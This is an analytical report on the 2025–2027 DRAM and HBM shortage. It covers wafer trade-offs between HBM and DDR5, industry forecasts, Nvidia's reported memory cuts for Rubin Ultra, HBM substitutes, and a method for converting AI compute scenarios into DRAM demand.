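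Over the same two years, the limit on accelerator production moved from packaging to memory. The four designers used 98–99% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the winter of 2024–2025 and about 85% after TSMC expanded it, while their share of HBM rose. Epoch AI notes that customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines in them. The memory limit seems likely to persist, since TrendForce expects CoWoS-type packaging capacity to grow by 83% by the end of 2027, about twice as fast as HBM stacking capacity at the two Korean makers.

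### Why HBM could not outbid everything else

AI companies can outbid phone makers for the wafers needed to make HBM, but that isn't enough to secure them. In 2026, the strongest competition for those wafers came from server DDR5, which cloud companies also buy.

A memory maker deciding what to make compares revenue per wafer, which is the price per gigabyte times the number of good gigabytes the wafer yields. At a trade ratio of 3:1, HBM has to sell for three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5 to bring in the same revenue. HBM3E used to sell for four to five times as much as server DDR5, so an HBM wafer brought in roughly 1.3 to 1.7 times as much revenue. In December 2025, TrendForce expected the price multiple to shrink to between one and two by the end of 2026. An HBM wafer would then bring in between a third and two thirds as much revenue as a DDR5 wafer, before counting the extra cost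 of stacking.

TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that wafers for 64 GB server modules began to bring in more revenue and more profit than HBM wafers in the first quarter of 2026. Much of this change came from the difference in contracts. DDR5 prices rose every quarter, while HBM prices for 2026 were set in talks that had begun in a weak market.

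If a wafer yields three times as many gigabits of DDR5 as of HBM, HBM at $1.67 per gigabit earns as much per wafer as DDR5 at about $0.56 per gigabit, or $285 for a 64 GB module. When the module sells for more than this break-even price, the maker gives up revenue by producing HBM. At the $3.70 per gigabit that TrendForce forecasts for HBM in 2027, the break-even price would be about $630.

This let the makers credibly threaten to switch from HBM to DDR5 in negotiations, because DDR5 would earn them more. Some shifted wafers back to DDR5 in late 2025, and suppliers reopened HBM3E contracts for 2026 that they considered too cheap. The effect on 2027 prices is much larger. TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise by 122%, and the price of HBM4 to rise from at least $2.05 per gigabit to between $3 and $5.50. The 288 GB of HBM4 in a Rubin GPU would then cost between $6,900 and $12,700,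 up from at least $4,700.

Buyers appear willing to pay. Sean reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to the end of October 2026, and that its finance chief attributed the increase mainly to multi-year memory purchases. But when a cloud company pays more for HBM, memory makers move wafers away from DDR5, and the same company then pays more for the memory in its servers. It needs both kinds, because an accelerator needs a server around it. Higher bids can therefore shift the shortage from one part of the data center to another. Giving data centers more memory overall takes new factories, denser processes or fewer phones and PCs.

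### HBM's share of DRAM wafers

In late September 2026, Reuters reported an estimate by Kim Taewoo, an executive vice president at Samsung, that HBM would take nearly 30% of the industry's DRAM wafer capacity in 2027, up from about 20%. The report is summarized by two Chinese outlets, 卜 (2026), in *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*, and 金融界's *三星高管预计HBM明年将占DRAM全球产能近三成，称或限制传统DRAM供应* (2026). Samsung has an interest in making DRAM look scarce, but TrendForce had published almost the same shares in June:

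| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of DRAM wafers | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| HBM's share of DRAM bits | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| Implied trade ratio | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The last row divides the bits per wafer for all other DRAM by the bits per wafer for HBM. At the end of 2026, for example, HBM accounts for 9% of bits and 22% of wafers, and other DRAM for 91% and 78%, which gives a ratio of 2.9. TrendForce usually gives the ratio as three to four. The ratios implied by its figures are lower, which makes sense because "other DRAM" includes products older and less dense than DDR5, and rounding can shift each result by a few tenths.

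Estimates for each maker vary more. The table, in thousands of wafers a month, combines figures from SamMobile (2025), Sean and TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 170 | 150–180 | 280 |
| SK Hynix | about 170 | 150–200 | 260 |
| Micron | 40–50 | about 100 by year-end | no estimate |

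Some of these figures are the wafers that makers process for HBM, and others are the capacity for adding vias, which is an upper limit. The 150,000 for Samsung in 2026 refers to wafers in production, about half of which were HBM4, while the 180,000 is closer to capacity.

Samsung's expansion also seems to be running late. At the end of 2025, it reportedly planned to reach 250,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. By September 2026, industry estimates put its capacity at 180,000 wafers a month for the year and expected it to reach 250,000 only in 2027.

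By the high estimates, the three makers could process about 480,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026, or 22% of a world total of 2.2 million, though the world total may be lower. Burch puts total DRAM capacity in February 2026 at 680,000 wafers a month for Samsung and 620,000 for SK Hynix, and 380,000 HBM wafers would be 29% of their combined capacity. The two companies probably don't use all their HBM capacity, and the smaller HBM shares of Micron and other DRAM makers probably bring the average down.

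If total capacity didn't change, raising HBM's share of wafers from 20% to 30% would leave conventional DRAM with 70 of every 100 wafers instead of 80, a loss of 12.5%. News reports often exaggerate how much this shift reduces the supply for other buyers. 卜 suggests that it could squeeze conventional DRAM by two to three times the change in HBM's share, and Sean makes a similar claim. Both misapply the trade ratio to the wafers lost.

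### What caused the shortage

The usual explanation for the shortage is that memory makers moved wafers from conventional DRAM to HBM, and the size of the shift is consistent with this. HBM's share of DRAM wafers rose from 18% to 22% during 2026, which left conventional DRAM with about 5% fewer wafers than it would otherwise have had. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) estimates that DRAM supply in 2026 fell only 1–2% short of demand, but that is the gap at very high prices. At early 2025 prices, buyers would have wanted far more. Small shortfalls have large effects on memory prices because servers and phones don't work without memory and makers can't add much output within a year.

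The shift of wafers to HBM explains the timing of the shortage less well. HBM had been growing quickly since 2024, but DRAM prices didn't surge until autumn 2025, and some makers then moved wafers from HBM back to DDR5. The earlier shift left the market with little spare supply, but something else must have used up what remained.

Memory supply had little slack partly because investment had been low. According to CSIS, memory sales rose nearly 79% to $165 billion in 2024, which implies sales of about $92 billion during the 2023 slump. A new factory costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to start producing, so factories that could have helped in 2026 needed approval around the time of that slump. Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*, a blog post citing TrendForce, puts 2026 investment at roughly $20 billion for Samsung, $20.5 billion for SK Hynix and $13.5 billion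 for Micron. Much of that money went to HBM4 equipment and denser processes rather than new wafer capacity. SK Hynix's next plant, M15X, was to start at 10,000 wafers a month, less than 2% of the company's capacity.

Used equipment was a smaller problem. Samsung and SK Hynix normally sell old machines to lower-cost manufacturers, who use them to make more memory. Burch reports that the two companies put working machines in storage instead, because they feared American retaliation if the machines reached buyers with ties to China. It's hard to say how much this reduced output.

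Demand from servers explains the timing better. Companies that use AI models in their products need conventional servers as well as accelerators. These servers run the software that agents call on, store data and hold the parts of the KV cache that don't fit in HBM. TrendForce puts growth in server shipments at 17% in 2026 and expects faster growth in 2027, which it attributes partly to AI agents. CSIS projects that data centers will use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. HBM is 9% of DRAM bits and 22% of wafers, so most of the memory in data centers must be other kinds.

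DRAM inventories fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December, according to Burch. Server shipments were growing by less than 20% a year, too slowly for use alone to explain the drop, so some of that memory probably went into customers' own stocks. TrendForce also describes cloud companies expanding their DDR5 inventories at the time. Once the largest buyers did so, others had to order early or risk going without.

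In the most famous example, OpenAI reportedly reached agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix in October 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month for Stargate, its data center project. CSIS equates that with about 40% of world DRAM output. Burch argues that OpenAI was buying far more than it needed and raises the possibility that it wanted to keep memory expensive so that people couldn't run AI models on their own devices.

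Burch assumes that 10 gigawatts of data centers would hold about 3 million GB200 boards, each with two accelerators and a CPU, and that each board needs about half a wafer of memory, counting both HBM and LPDDR5X. Burch arrives at 3 million wafers, less than 30% of the 10.8 million that OpenAI would receive in a year. But half a wafer for each of 3 million boards is 1.5 million wafers, so on these assumptions OpenAI's excess supply would be even larger.

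The excess is so large that the 900,000 wafers a month are unlikely to be an ordinary order. With its LPDDR5X halved, a Rubin needs about 0.41 wafers of memory, so 10.8 million wafers a year would supply 26 million Rubins. Nvidia had shipped about 3 million Blackwells through October 2025. The monthly figure is 69% of Samsung's and SK Hynix's combined capacity in February 2026, and both companies had other customers under contract. A South Korean presidential adviser said OpenAI was "seeking to order 900,000 semiconductor wafers in 2029" but gave no monthly figures for earlier years. Burch concedes that the 40% share rests on projections of future capacity.

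The agreements therefore look more like a claim on future supply than a large purchase in 2025. They could still have raised prices immediately, since other buyers had to consider that much of the supply might be taken. Burch offers no direct evidence that OpenAI meant to block competition from personal devices. A company that expected to grow quickly would have had an ordinary reason to reserve memory.

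HBM production and slow factory construction made a shortage likely, while server demand and early ordering determined when it began and how sharply prices rose. Early ordering matters for forecasts because it can reverse. Companies that have built up inventory can stop buying for a few months, but that would not recover the wafers already used for HBM or make up for factories that weren't started in 2023.

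### Forecasts for 2027

TrendForce expects the gap between DRAM supply and demand to widen in 2027. Several makers plan to open new production lines, but equipment won't be ready for a meaningful increase until the second half of the year, and substantial output will follow only in 2028. TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* forecasts that the total number of DRAM bits will grow by 24%.

TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts that HBM supply will grow 50–60% in bits, too little to meet demand. Planned stacking capacity partly supports this growth forecast. If Samsung and SK Hynix go from 380,000 to 540,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2027, their capacity will grow by 42%, and Micron is expanding faster from a smaller base. Better yields would add to output. Samsung's HBM4 yield reportedly rose from about 60% to nearly 80% in six months, which alone would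 produce about a third more HBM4 from the same wafers.

In June, TrendForce forecast that HBM would rise from 9% to 13% of DRAM bits. With total bits growing by 24%, that implies almost 80% growth in HBM bits, but TrendForce's August forecast was only 50–60%. The difference may be partly because Nvidia was by then considering smaller memories for its next accelerator. TrendForce may also have used year-end figures for the shares and full-year figures for the growth rate. The August forecast is safer to use for scenarios.

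TrendForce expects AI chip shipments to grow by 54% in 2027. If the total number of HBM bits grows by 50–60%, the average amount of HBM per chip will hardly change, after rising quickly for several years.

Conventional DRAM supply would still grow by about 21% if total bits rise 24% and HBM bits rise 50–60%. TrendForce's forecast of a wider gap therefore depends on demand growing faster than that, mainly from servers, since it expects phone and laptop shipments to fall.

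The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell disagrees and expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 as DRAM capacity expands and demand patterns shift, followed by growth through 2028 and a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*). Counterpoint, another research firm, expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027, which is close to TrendForce's forecast of increases of only 0–5% a quarter by then. Prices can level off at a high level while buyers still can't get all the memory they want.

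TrendForce has the stronger case on supply in 2027, because customers have already booked most of that year's output and a factory that starts production late in the year can't add much. TechInsights goes further in *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* and expects the shortage to last until at least late in the decade. Chinese makers are the main uncertainty. EconoTimes reports that most of the factory capacity planned in China should become available within two years, and a Beijing consultancy may know more about those plans or give them more weight.

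Sigmaintell's forecast is more plausible on the demand side. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending rises by 50%. For every $100 they spend in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027, but the amount left for everything except memory would fall from $53 to $48. It is hard to see how that smaller amount could cover 54% more AI chips and the buildings and power to run them. Either the 68% is too high or the companies will have to buy less memory than TrendForce expects. TrendForce notes that some of them already spend more cash than they take in, and it treats their future investment as a key uncertainty.

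TrendForce's forecasts also deserve some caution, because it missed the start of the shortage and then underestimated price increases for two quarters in a row. It could be equally slow to see the end. Samsung's prediction that the shortage will last through 2028 deserves even less weight, because Samsung was persuading customers to sign multi-year contracts at the time.

If the DDR5 shortage eased, accelerator production would benefit only after a delay. Memory makers would have a reason to move wafers back to HBM, but they would need equipment for vias and stacking, and HBM takes more than two quarters to produce. Growth of 50–60% in HBM bits is therefore a reasonable estimate for 2027 under either forecast. Designers who want to ship more accelerators than that allows will have to put less memory in each one.

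## How chip designers cut memory per accelerator when supply ran short

By the summer of 2026, Nvidia was testing accelerators with less memory. It announced its next accelerator, Rubin Ultra, with 1 TB of HBM for release in the second half of 2027, but some test versions have only 192 GB, a third less than Rubin, according to press reports. Nvidia has also reduced the memory surrounding its accelerators, and several cloud companies are considering less HBM for their own chips.

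### Rubin Ultra's memory

According to 凤凰网's *英伟达据称测试降配版Rubin Ultra GPU，HBM短缺下芯片厂商如何破局？* (2026), Huang introduced Rubin Ultra in March 2025 with 1 TB of HBM4E in 16 stacks. That is about 3.6 times Rubin's memory, so one new model would have multiplied memory by as much as the whole progression from the H100 to the B300 did. Nvidia gave the same figure at GTC in 2026. Shilov's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* describes a package with four processor dies and a new rack, Kyber, with room for 144 packages.

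Nvidia doesn't seem to have published any other capacity since then. The lower figures come from analysts and from news reports with unnamed sources.

Accounts differ on when the first cut happened. The hardware news site Wccftech reports that Nvidia went from 16-high to 12-high stacks because Micron and SK Hynix had yield problems, but TrendForce says the 12-high stack had been the baseline since 2025. Sixteen stacks reach the advertised 1 TB only if each holds 64 GB, which takes sixteen 4 GB dies. *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that SK Hynix showed a 12-high HBM4E stack with 48 GB in June 2026, and sixteen of those hold 768 GB. If TrendForce is right, Nvidia was still advertising a third more memory than its engineers were planning for.

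In August 2026, TrendForce reported that Nvidia was also evaluating three smaller options: 8-high HBM4E, 12-high HBM4 and 8-high HBM4. TrendForce didn't give capacities, but the die sizes determine them:

| Stack | GB per stack | GB with 16 stacks | GB with 8 stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-high HBM4E | 64 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 12-high HBM4E | 48 | 768 | 384 |
| 8-high HBM4E | 32 | 512 | 256 |
| 12-high HBM4 | 36 | 576 | 288 |
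| 8-high HBM4 | 24 | 384 | 192 |

A few days later, the technology news outlet The Information reported that Nvidia had tested at least three versions of Rubin Ultra with less memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, which relayed the report, some have 192 or 256 GB and some have fewer than 16 stacks. Both capacities appear in the last column of the table, so these versions probably use eight 8-high stacks, with HBM4 for 192 GB and HBM4E for 256 GB.

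A package with eight stacks may also have fewer processors. Wccftech reports that Nvidia reduced Rubin Ultra from four processor dies to two. If so, memory per die falls from 256 GB in the original design to 96 GB in the smallest test version, which has 192 GB in total. That is a cut of about 63% per die, compared with 81% for the whole package. Rubin has 144 GB per die, so the 192 GB version would have a third less memory than Rubin, both per die and per package.

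TrendForce gives two reasons for the tests. It expects the 2027 DRAM shortage to limit the wafers available for HBM, and memory makers may not qualify 12-high HBM4E with Nvidia, or reach a good yield, in time. It also says Nvidia cares most about the speed of each memory connection and would therefore cut the number of layers. A shorter stack has as many connections, so its bandwidth stays the same while its capacity falls. With HBM4E at 14 to 16 gigabits per second per connection, eight stacks would supply 29 to 33 TB/s. With improved HBM4 at 11 to 12 gigabits, they would supply 23 to 25 TB/s, still more than Rubin's 19.2. The 192 GB version could therefore have higher memory bandwidth than Rubin despite its smaller capacity.

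The latest report, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026), points the same way. It said on September 8 that Nvidia was leaning toward 8-high stacks, which would rule out two of TrendForce's four options but leave the HBM generation and the number of stacks open. Nvidia doesn't appear to have announced a final specification by early December. In *Rubin Ultra HBM Specs in Flux as Supply Tightens* (2026), TrendForce expects verification in the second half of 2026 to settle the specification, while 권 (2026) notes in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* that Nvidia can still adjust the design before the launch.

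Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that "our roadmap is intact" in response to a report that the Kyber rack had slipped to 2028. It didn't confirm or deny anything about memory in that statement.

### Cuts around the accelerator

Nvidia halved Rubin's LPDDR5X first. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) reported the cut in June and explained that the three memory makers planned to supply only about 60% of the low-power DRAM Nvidia needed for 2027. If that need assumed full-size modules, the supply would have equipped about 60% of the systems Nvidia planned, and halving the memory in each raises that to about 120%. TrendForce says Nvidia wants the additional units partly for racks of Vera CPUs without accelerators. It stresses that Nvidia's total demand for memory hasn't fallen.

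Nvidia's documents are consistent with this account but don't confirm it. The June datasheet lists 54 TB of LPDDR5X for the Rubin rack, and by late October Nvidia's product page listed "up to 54 TB". The added "up to" is weak evidence, since a footnote in the datasheet already described every value as a maximum. The datasheet also lists a smaller system, the Vera Rubin NVL4, with four Rubins, two Veras and 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X. That is 375 GB per Rubin, the same as the halved amount, so Nvidia evidently considers that amount workable for at least some customers.

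According to TrendForce, cloud companies and server makers also put smaller DDR5 modules in their servers in the first half of 2026. Several cloud companies are considering putting less HBM in their next in-house accelerators, though TrendForce doesn't name them or say how much less.

Nvidia has not explained the cut from 2.3 TB to 2 TB that ServerNews reported for the eight-Rubin server. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) reports the same cut but says that each Rubin still has 288 GB. Until Nvidia explains the difference, 288 GB is the better assumption for each Rubin.

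### More accelerators from the same memory

Ten million accelerators with 288 GB of HBM each need 2.88 EB in total, which is enough for 15 million accelerators with 192 GB each.

Shorter stacks add a little to this because fewer of them fail. If each bonding step succeeds 99% of the time, the 15 million becomes about 15.6 million, and at 98% it becomes 16.3 million. Using HBM4 instead of HBM4E would also avoid the uncertain early yields of a new generation.

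Making 15 million accelerators with 64 memory dies each, instead of 10 million with 96, uses the same number of memory dies and adds no work for the bonding machines. But it takes 50% more of everything else, including processor dies, base dies and packaging capacity. Packaging capacity might be available, since TrendForce expects it to grow about twice as fast as HBM stacking capacity through 2027.

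Electricity could be harder to find. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data center can run 40,000 Rubins, which is 2.5 kilowatts each, including surrounding equipment. At that rate, 10 million accelerators need 25 gigawatts and 15 million need 37.5 gigawatts. A company that is short of power would prefer more memory in each accelerator, while one that has power but not enough HBM would prefer more accelerators with less memory each.

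Removing 96 GB also saves between $2,300 and $4,200 per accelerator at the $3 to $5.50 per gigabit that TrendForce forecasts for HBM4 in 2027. The original 1 TB of memory would have cost between $25,000 and $45,000 per accelerator, even if HBM4E were no more expensive than HBM4.

### What large models lose

A model with 10 trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 5 TB. That requires at least 18 accelerators with 288 GB or 27 with 192 GB. Either group has only 184 GB left for KV caches, too little for even one of the 500 GB caches that Dean's hypothetical model would need for a task with 400,000 tokens. (The scaling factors in Nvidia's FP4 format raise the minimum to 20 and 30.)

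This is why Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, expects cloud companies to reconsider how many accelerators a large model needs. But nobody would run such a model on the minimum number of accelerators, so it is more useful to compare whole racks that serve many tasks from one copy of the weights. The table does this for Dean's model, assuming 500 GB of cache per task and Rubin's memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s for every accelerator. The token rates are upper limits because they leave out communication and prompt processing.

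| | 10 million at 288 GB, 72 per rack | 15 million at 192 GB, 72 per rack | 15 million at 192 GB, 144 per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM per rack, TB | 20.7 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| HBM used for weights in all racks, EB | 0.69 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Tasks per rack | 31 | 17 | 45 |
| Tasks in all racks, million | 4.3 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Tokens per second in all racks, million | 290 | 363 | 471 |

With 72 accelerators per rack, the smaller memories reduce the number of simultaneous tasks by 18%, although total HBM is the same. There are 50% more racks, and each holds its own copy of the weights, which leaves less space for caches. Total output still rises by 25% because the additional accelerators add bandwidth and each accelerator reads less data per token.

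With 144 accelerators per rack, the smaller memories do better on both measures because more accelerators share each copy of the weights. Nvidia's plan for larger racks makes it easier to put less memory in each package, as long as the links between packages are fast enough.

When a model runs on many accelerators, each one keeps its share of the weights and exchanges small intermediate results with the others after each step. Dean's model has 250 layers and a width of 50,000. With 31 tasks, two exchanges per layer and 2 bytes per number, each accelerator must receive about 1.5 GB for every token. That takes at least 0.5 milliseconds inside a Rubin rack, where Nvidia lists 3 TB/s of link bandwidth per accelerator, and at least 3.4 milliseconds over the network between racks, at 0.45 TB/s. Reading the memory takes 15 milliseconds, so the links inside the rack hardly slow the model down, while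 the network adds more than a fifth to the time. Each exchange also has a fixed delay, which can add up over 500 exchanges per token.

Fast links therefore help most when a model and its caches fit within one rack, which works as a single system according to 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*. They help much less in servers with eight accelerators. Holding the 5 TB model would take four such servers at 192 GB per accelerator, or three at 288 GB, and much of the traffic would cross the slower network.

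The links also cost money. SemiAnalysis, cited by 凤凰网, thinks the money Nvidia saves on HBM will go to switches and optical connections. Nvidia also lowered the link speed within the rack from 3.6 to 3 TB/s in its final Rubin specifications, so designers can't assume that links will get faster whenever memory shrinks.

### Substitutes for HBM

Some substitutes reduce the amount of DRAM a model needs, and others shift the demand to a different kind of DRAM.

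The simplest way to cut memory is to store weights with fewer bits. At 8 bits per parameter, the 10-trillion-parameter model would need 10 TB, or at least 35 accelerators with 288 GB each. Going to 4 bits saves about half. But developers of large models have already been making this change, so much of the saving is already reflected in current demand. Going from 4 bits to 2 would leave only four possible values for each number.

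Compressing the KV cache has more potential for long tasks because the caches take up most of the memory. If developers halved the cache in Dean's example to 250 GB per task, a rack of 72 accelerators with 192 GB each could hold 35 tasks, compared with 31 at 288 GB each without the compression. Halving the cache would therefore more than make up for losing a third of the memory. However, Dean already seems to assume roughly tenfold compression, and further compression may reduce accuracy. Developers may also use the saved memory for longer contexts, as they have done with previous gains.

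Another option is SRAM, a much faster memory that chipmakers build into the processor die. Nvidia sells an accelerator, the Groq 3, that uses SRAM instead of HBM. According to Wccftech, it has 500 MB of SRAM and reads it at 150 TB/s, nearly eight times Rubin's bandwidth. But a rack of 256 chips has only 128 GB, according to the cloud provider Spheron. The 10-trillion-parameter model would need 10,000 of these chips, or 40 racks, and a single 500 GB cache would fill almost four more.

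Nvidia therefore offers the Groq racks as a companion to Rubin racks. It projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for trillion-parameter models when customers combine the two. Even a small part of that gain would reduce the DRAM needed per token, because each Rubin would help produce more tokens. The SRAM uses no DRAM wafers, but it occupies area on the advanced logic wafers that other accelerators need.

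GDDR7 gives a smaller saving. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025) estimate in *Another Giant Leap* that GDDR7 costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM. Nvidia planned the Rubin CPX, an accelerator for prefill, with 128 GB of GDDR7 and 20 PFLOP/s of dense FP4 compute. At trade ratios of 1.7 for GDDR7 and 3 for HBM, the CPX needs about 11 DDR5-equivalent gigabytes per PFLOP/s, compared with 25 for Rubin.

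The CPX reduces memory demand only if it replaces Rubins that would otherwise process prompts. One rack that Nvidia announced added 144 CPX chips to the usual 72 Rubins, which would have increased the wafer area needed for accelerator memory by half. The rack would have done more work but used more DRAM from the same factories. Nvidia has since all but dropped the GDDR7 version of the CPX.

Moving caches from HBM to LPDDR5X has the same weakness. It saves about two thirds of the wafer area per gigabyte, but LPDDR5X comes from the same DRAM makers and is scarce too. It is also slower. The 36 Veras in a Rubin rack can read about 43 TB/s in total, so fetching a 500 GB cache takes 12 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 from the rack's HBM. That is too slow to repeat for every token but fast enough for an agent that needs its cache back once after waiting for another program. With 54 TB of LPDDR5X,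 a rack can hold at most 108 such caches, or 54 if the memory is halved. Nvidia cut LPDDR5X, which could have held caches in place of HBM, before deciding how much HBM to cut.

Flash storage avoids the problem because it isn't DRAM. Operators can keep the caches of long-paused tasks on flash drives, but reading them back takes longer, so flash can't replace HBM for tasks in progress.

In August 2026 Nvidia also announced NVHBM, which moves the memory controller from the processor into the HBM stack's base die. Nvidia says this gives up to 30% more bandwidth, and it plans to use the same technology in its future GPUs. NVHBM doesn't reduce the wafer area per gigabyte, but it could make a smaller memory more acceptable, since the added bandwidth would let an accelerator with less capacity produce tokens faster.

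### Forecasting memory per accelerator

From the H100 in 2022 to the B300 in 2025, Nvidia's memory per accelerator grew by about 53% a year. If that trend had continued, an accelerator released in 2027 would have about 680 GB. Nvidia announced 1,024 GB and has reportedly tested 192 GB, so the actual figure could be 50% above the trend or 72% below it. A million accelerators could therefore require from 0.19 to 1.02 EB of memory.

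The past trend came from a period when designers could usually buy more HBM if they were willing to pay for it. Larger memory is still useful because contexts are still growing, and AMD's MI455X, with 432 GB, gives Nvidia a reason not to cut too far. But each additional gigabyte is now more expensive and may also prevent Nvidia from selling another accelerator. If HBM becomes cheap again, designers can go back to taller stacks, possibly within a single product's lifetime.

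Price doesn't fully explain the cuts, since poor yields might have forced Nvidia to give up 12-high HBM4E even in a well-supplied market. That possibility also makes a simple trend in memory per accelerator unreliable.

When memory makers sell everything they produce, using less memory per accelerator increases the number of accelerators without reducing total HBM use. TrendForce expects HBM supply to grow by 50–60% in 2027. If average memory per accelerator stayed the same, the number of accelerators could also grow by 50–60%. If the average fell by a sixth, the number could grow by 80–92%. Rubin Ultra will arrive too late in 2027 to lower that year's average much, so most of the effect would come in 2028.

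## Converting a scenario's compute stock into memory supply

A scenario that adds 40 million H100-equivalents in a year needs about 2.9 EB of HBM if the new chips are Rubins and 4.6 EB if they are B300s. Mistaking the 40 million for a count of physical chips with 288 GB each would give 11.5 EB. Memory makers will produce roughly 3.6 EB of HBM in 2026, which would be enough for the Rubins but less than a third of what 40 million physical chips would need.

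### How published projections treat memory

The compute forecast for *AI 2027* gives more detail on memory than most. Dean lists 90 GB for the H100 (apparently an average of two versions), 141 GB for the H200, 192 GB for the B200, 768 GB for a large version of Rubin in 2027 and 1 TB for its successor. But Dean uses these capacities and their bandwidths to estimate how fast AI agents would run, not how many chips the industry can make. The production forecast includes HBM only as a growth rate of 1.65 times a year.

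That growth rate is too low for the chips Dean lists. In the forecast, yearly output grows from 3 million H100-sized dies in 2023 to 25 million in 2027, about eightfold. Dean expects Rubin to have 2.4 times the H100's die area. With 768 GB, it would have 320 GB per H100-sized area, four times as much as the H100. If all of 2027's output were such chips, HBM supply in gigabytes would have to grow 33-fold in four years, or 2.4 times a year. The Rubin that Nvidia sells has 144 GB per processor die, which lowers the required growth to about 2 times a year. Dean's forecast reaches that rate only before it is discounted for harder manufacturing.

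Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, published in 2024, also counts H100-equivalents. It estimates that chipmakers could supply 100 million (range 20 million to 400 million) for a single training run by 2030. In this estimate, chip production grows by 30–100% a year, limited mainly by HBM and advanced packaging. For HBM, Epoch cites growth forecasts of 60% a year from SK Hynix and 45% from an analyst firm, and notes that much of the growth in 2024 came from production lines that had made ordinary DRAM. The calculation uses these growth rates instead of gigabytes per chip.

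The 100 million H100-equivalents cover only one developer's training run. Epoch assumes that a leading developer has 10–40% of the world's AI chips and uses about 80% of them for training. If the developer's share is 25%, the world's stock would be 500 million H100-equivalents. At 80 GB each, they would have 40 EB of HBM. But Epoch expects developers to train in 8-bit formats by 2030, and a stock of Rubins counted in FP8 has only 33 GB per H100-equivalent, which would reduce the total to 16.5 EB.

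Europe 2031 measures compute in gigawatts. These can be converted into memory supply using an estimate from Upcurious' *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* that one gigawatt of Rubin-scale computing needs about 170,000 wafers of DRAM. Nvidia's own numbers give a similar result. At 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin, one gigawatt powers 400,000 Rubins. Each needs 0.41 wafers, including the halved LPDDR5X, for a total of 164,000 wafers.

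Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in the compute stock will slow to 1.25 times a year by the time the stock reaches about 370 gigawatts, so the last year adds 74 gigawatts. At 170,000 wafers per gigawatt, that requires 12.6 million wafers, about half of what the world's DRAM factories can process in 2026. In the forecast, growth is limited mainly by the number of lithography machines.

### The steps

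The conversion from a compute stock to a share of world DRAM output has seven steps:

1. Establish whether the scenario counts packages, dies, H100-equivalents or gigawatts. For H100-equivalents, find the number format.
2. Subtract the previous year's stock to get the year's net addition.
3. Add replacements for chips that retire.
4. Choose the accelerators that companies would buy that year, and divide the H100-equivalents by each model's computing power to get physical packages.
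5. Multiply by the fitted gigabytes per package, and divide by the share of packages that survive assembly.
6. Multiply the HBM by the trade ratio to get DDR5-equivalent gigabytes, and add the DRAM outside the package.
7. Compare the total with DRAM output over the period when memory makers would have started the wafers.

Retirement matters little while production is growing fast. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. If production grows by a factor of g each year and chips last L years, then:

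**Production = net addition ÷ (1 − 1/g^L)**

Dean's stock grows by a factor of 2.25 a year. If chips last four years, factories have to make only 4% more than the net addition to that stock, because the retiring chips were made when output was much lower. If the stock grew steadily by a factor of 1.25 a year instead, factories would have to make 69% more than the net addition. A scenario in which the buildout slows down can therefore still need a lot of memory to replace retiring chips.

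The right mix of chips in step 4 changes from year to year. In June 2026, DRAMeXchange, a TrendForce service, said AI chips designed by cloud companies were moving from 96 or 192 GB to 216 or 288 GB. It expected Rubin Ultra to have 384 GB in 2027. Reports emerged later that summer that Nvidia was testing 192 GB and 256 GB versions, so a scenario for late 2027 could reasonably use anything from 192 to 384 GB for Nvidia's newest chip.

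Packaging losses are small by comparison. Epoch AI uses yields of 95–99% for the established version of TSMC's packaging process and slightly lower yields for the version used in Blackwell. Designers also keep some HBM in stock. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and under Epoch's central assumptions, about $1.4 billion of that was HBM for AI chips. At $13.40 per GB, this is around 0.1 EB, so stockpiling can move only a little demand from one year to the next.

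The timing in step 7 has a somewhat larger effect. Accelerators that ship in 2027 contain memory from wafers started between about mid-2026 and mid-2027. TrendForce expects DRAM output to grow 24% in 2027, and at that rate, output half a year earlier is about 10% lower.

### World DRAM output

The most convenient figure for world DRAM output is 40 EB for 2026, from a Commercial Times article that TrendForce summarized. The newspaper calls this "global DRAM capacity" without explaining whether it means the gigabytes actually produced or what factories could produce if every wafer held ordinary DRAM. The difference matters because an HBM wafer yields fewer gigabytes than an ordinary DRAM wafer.

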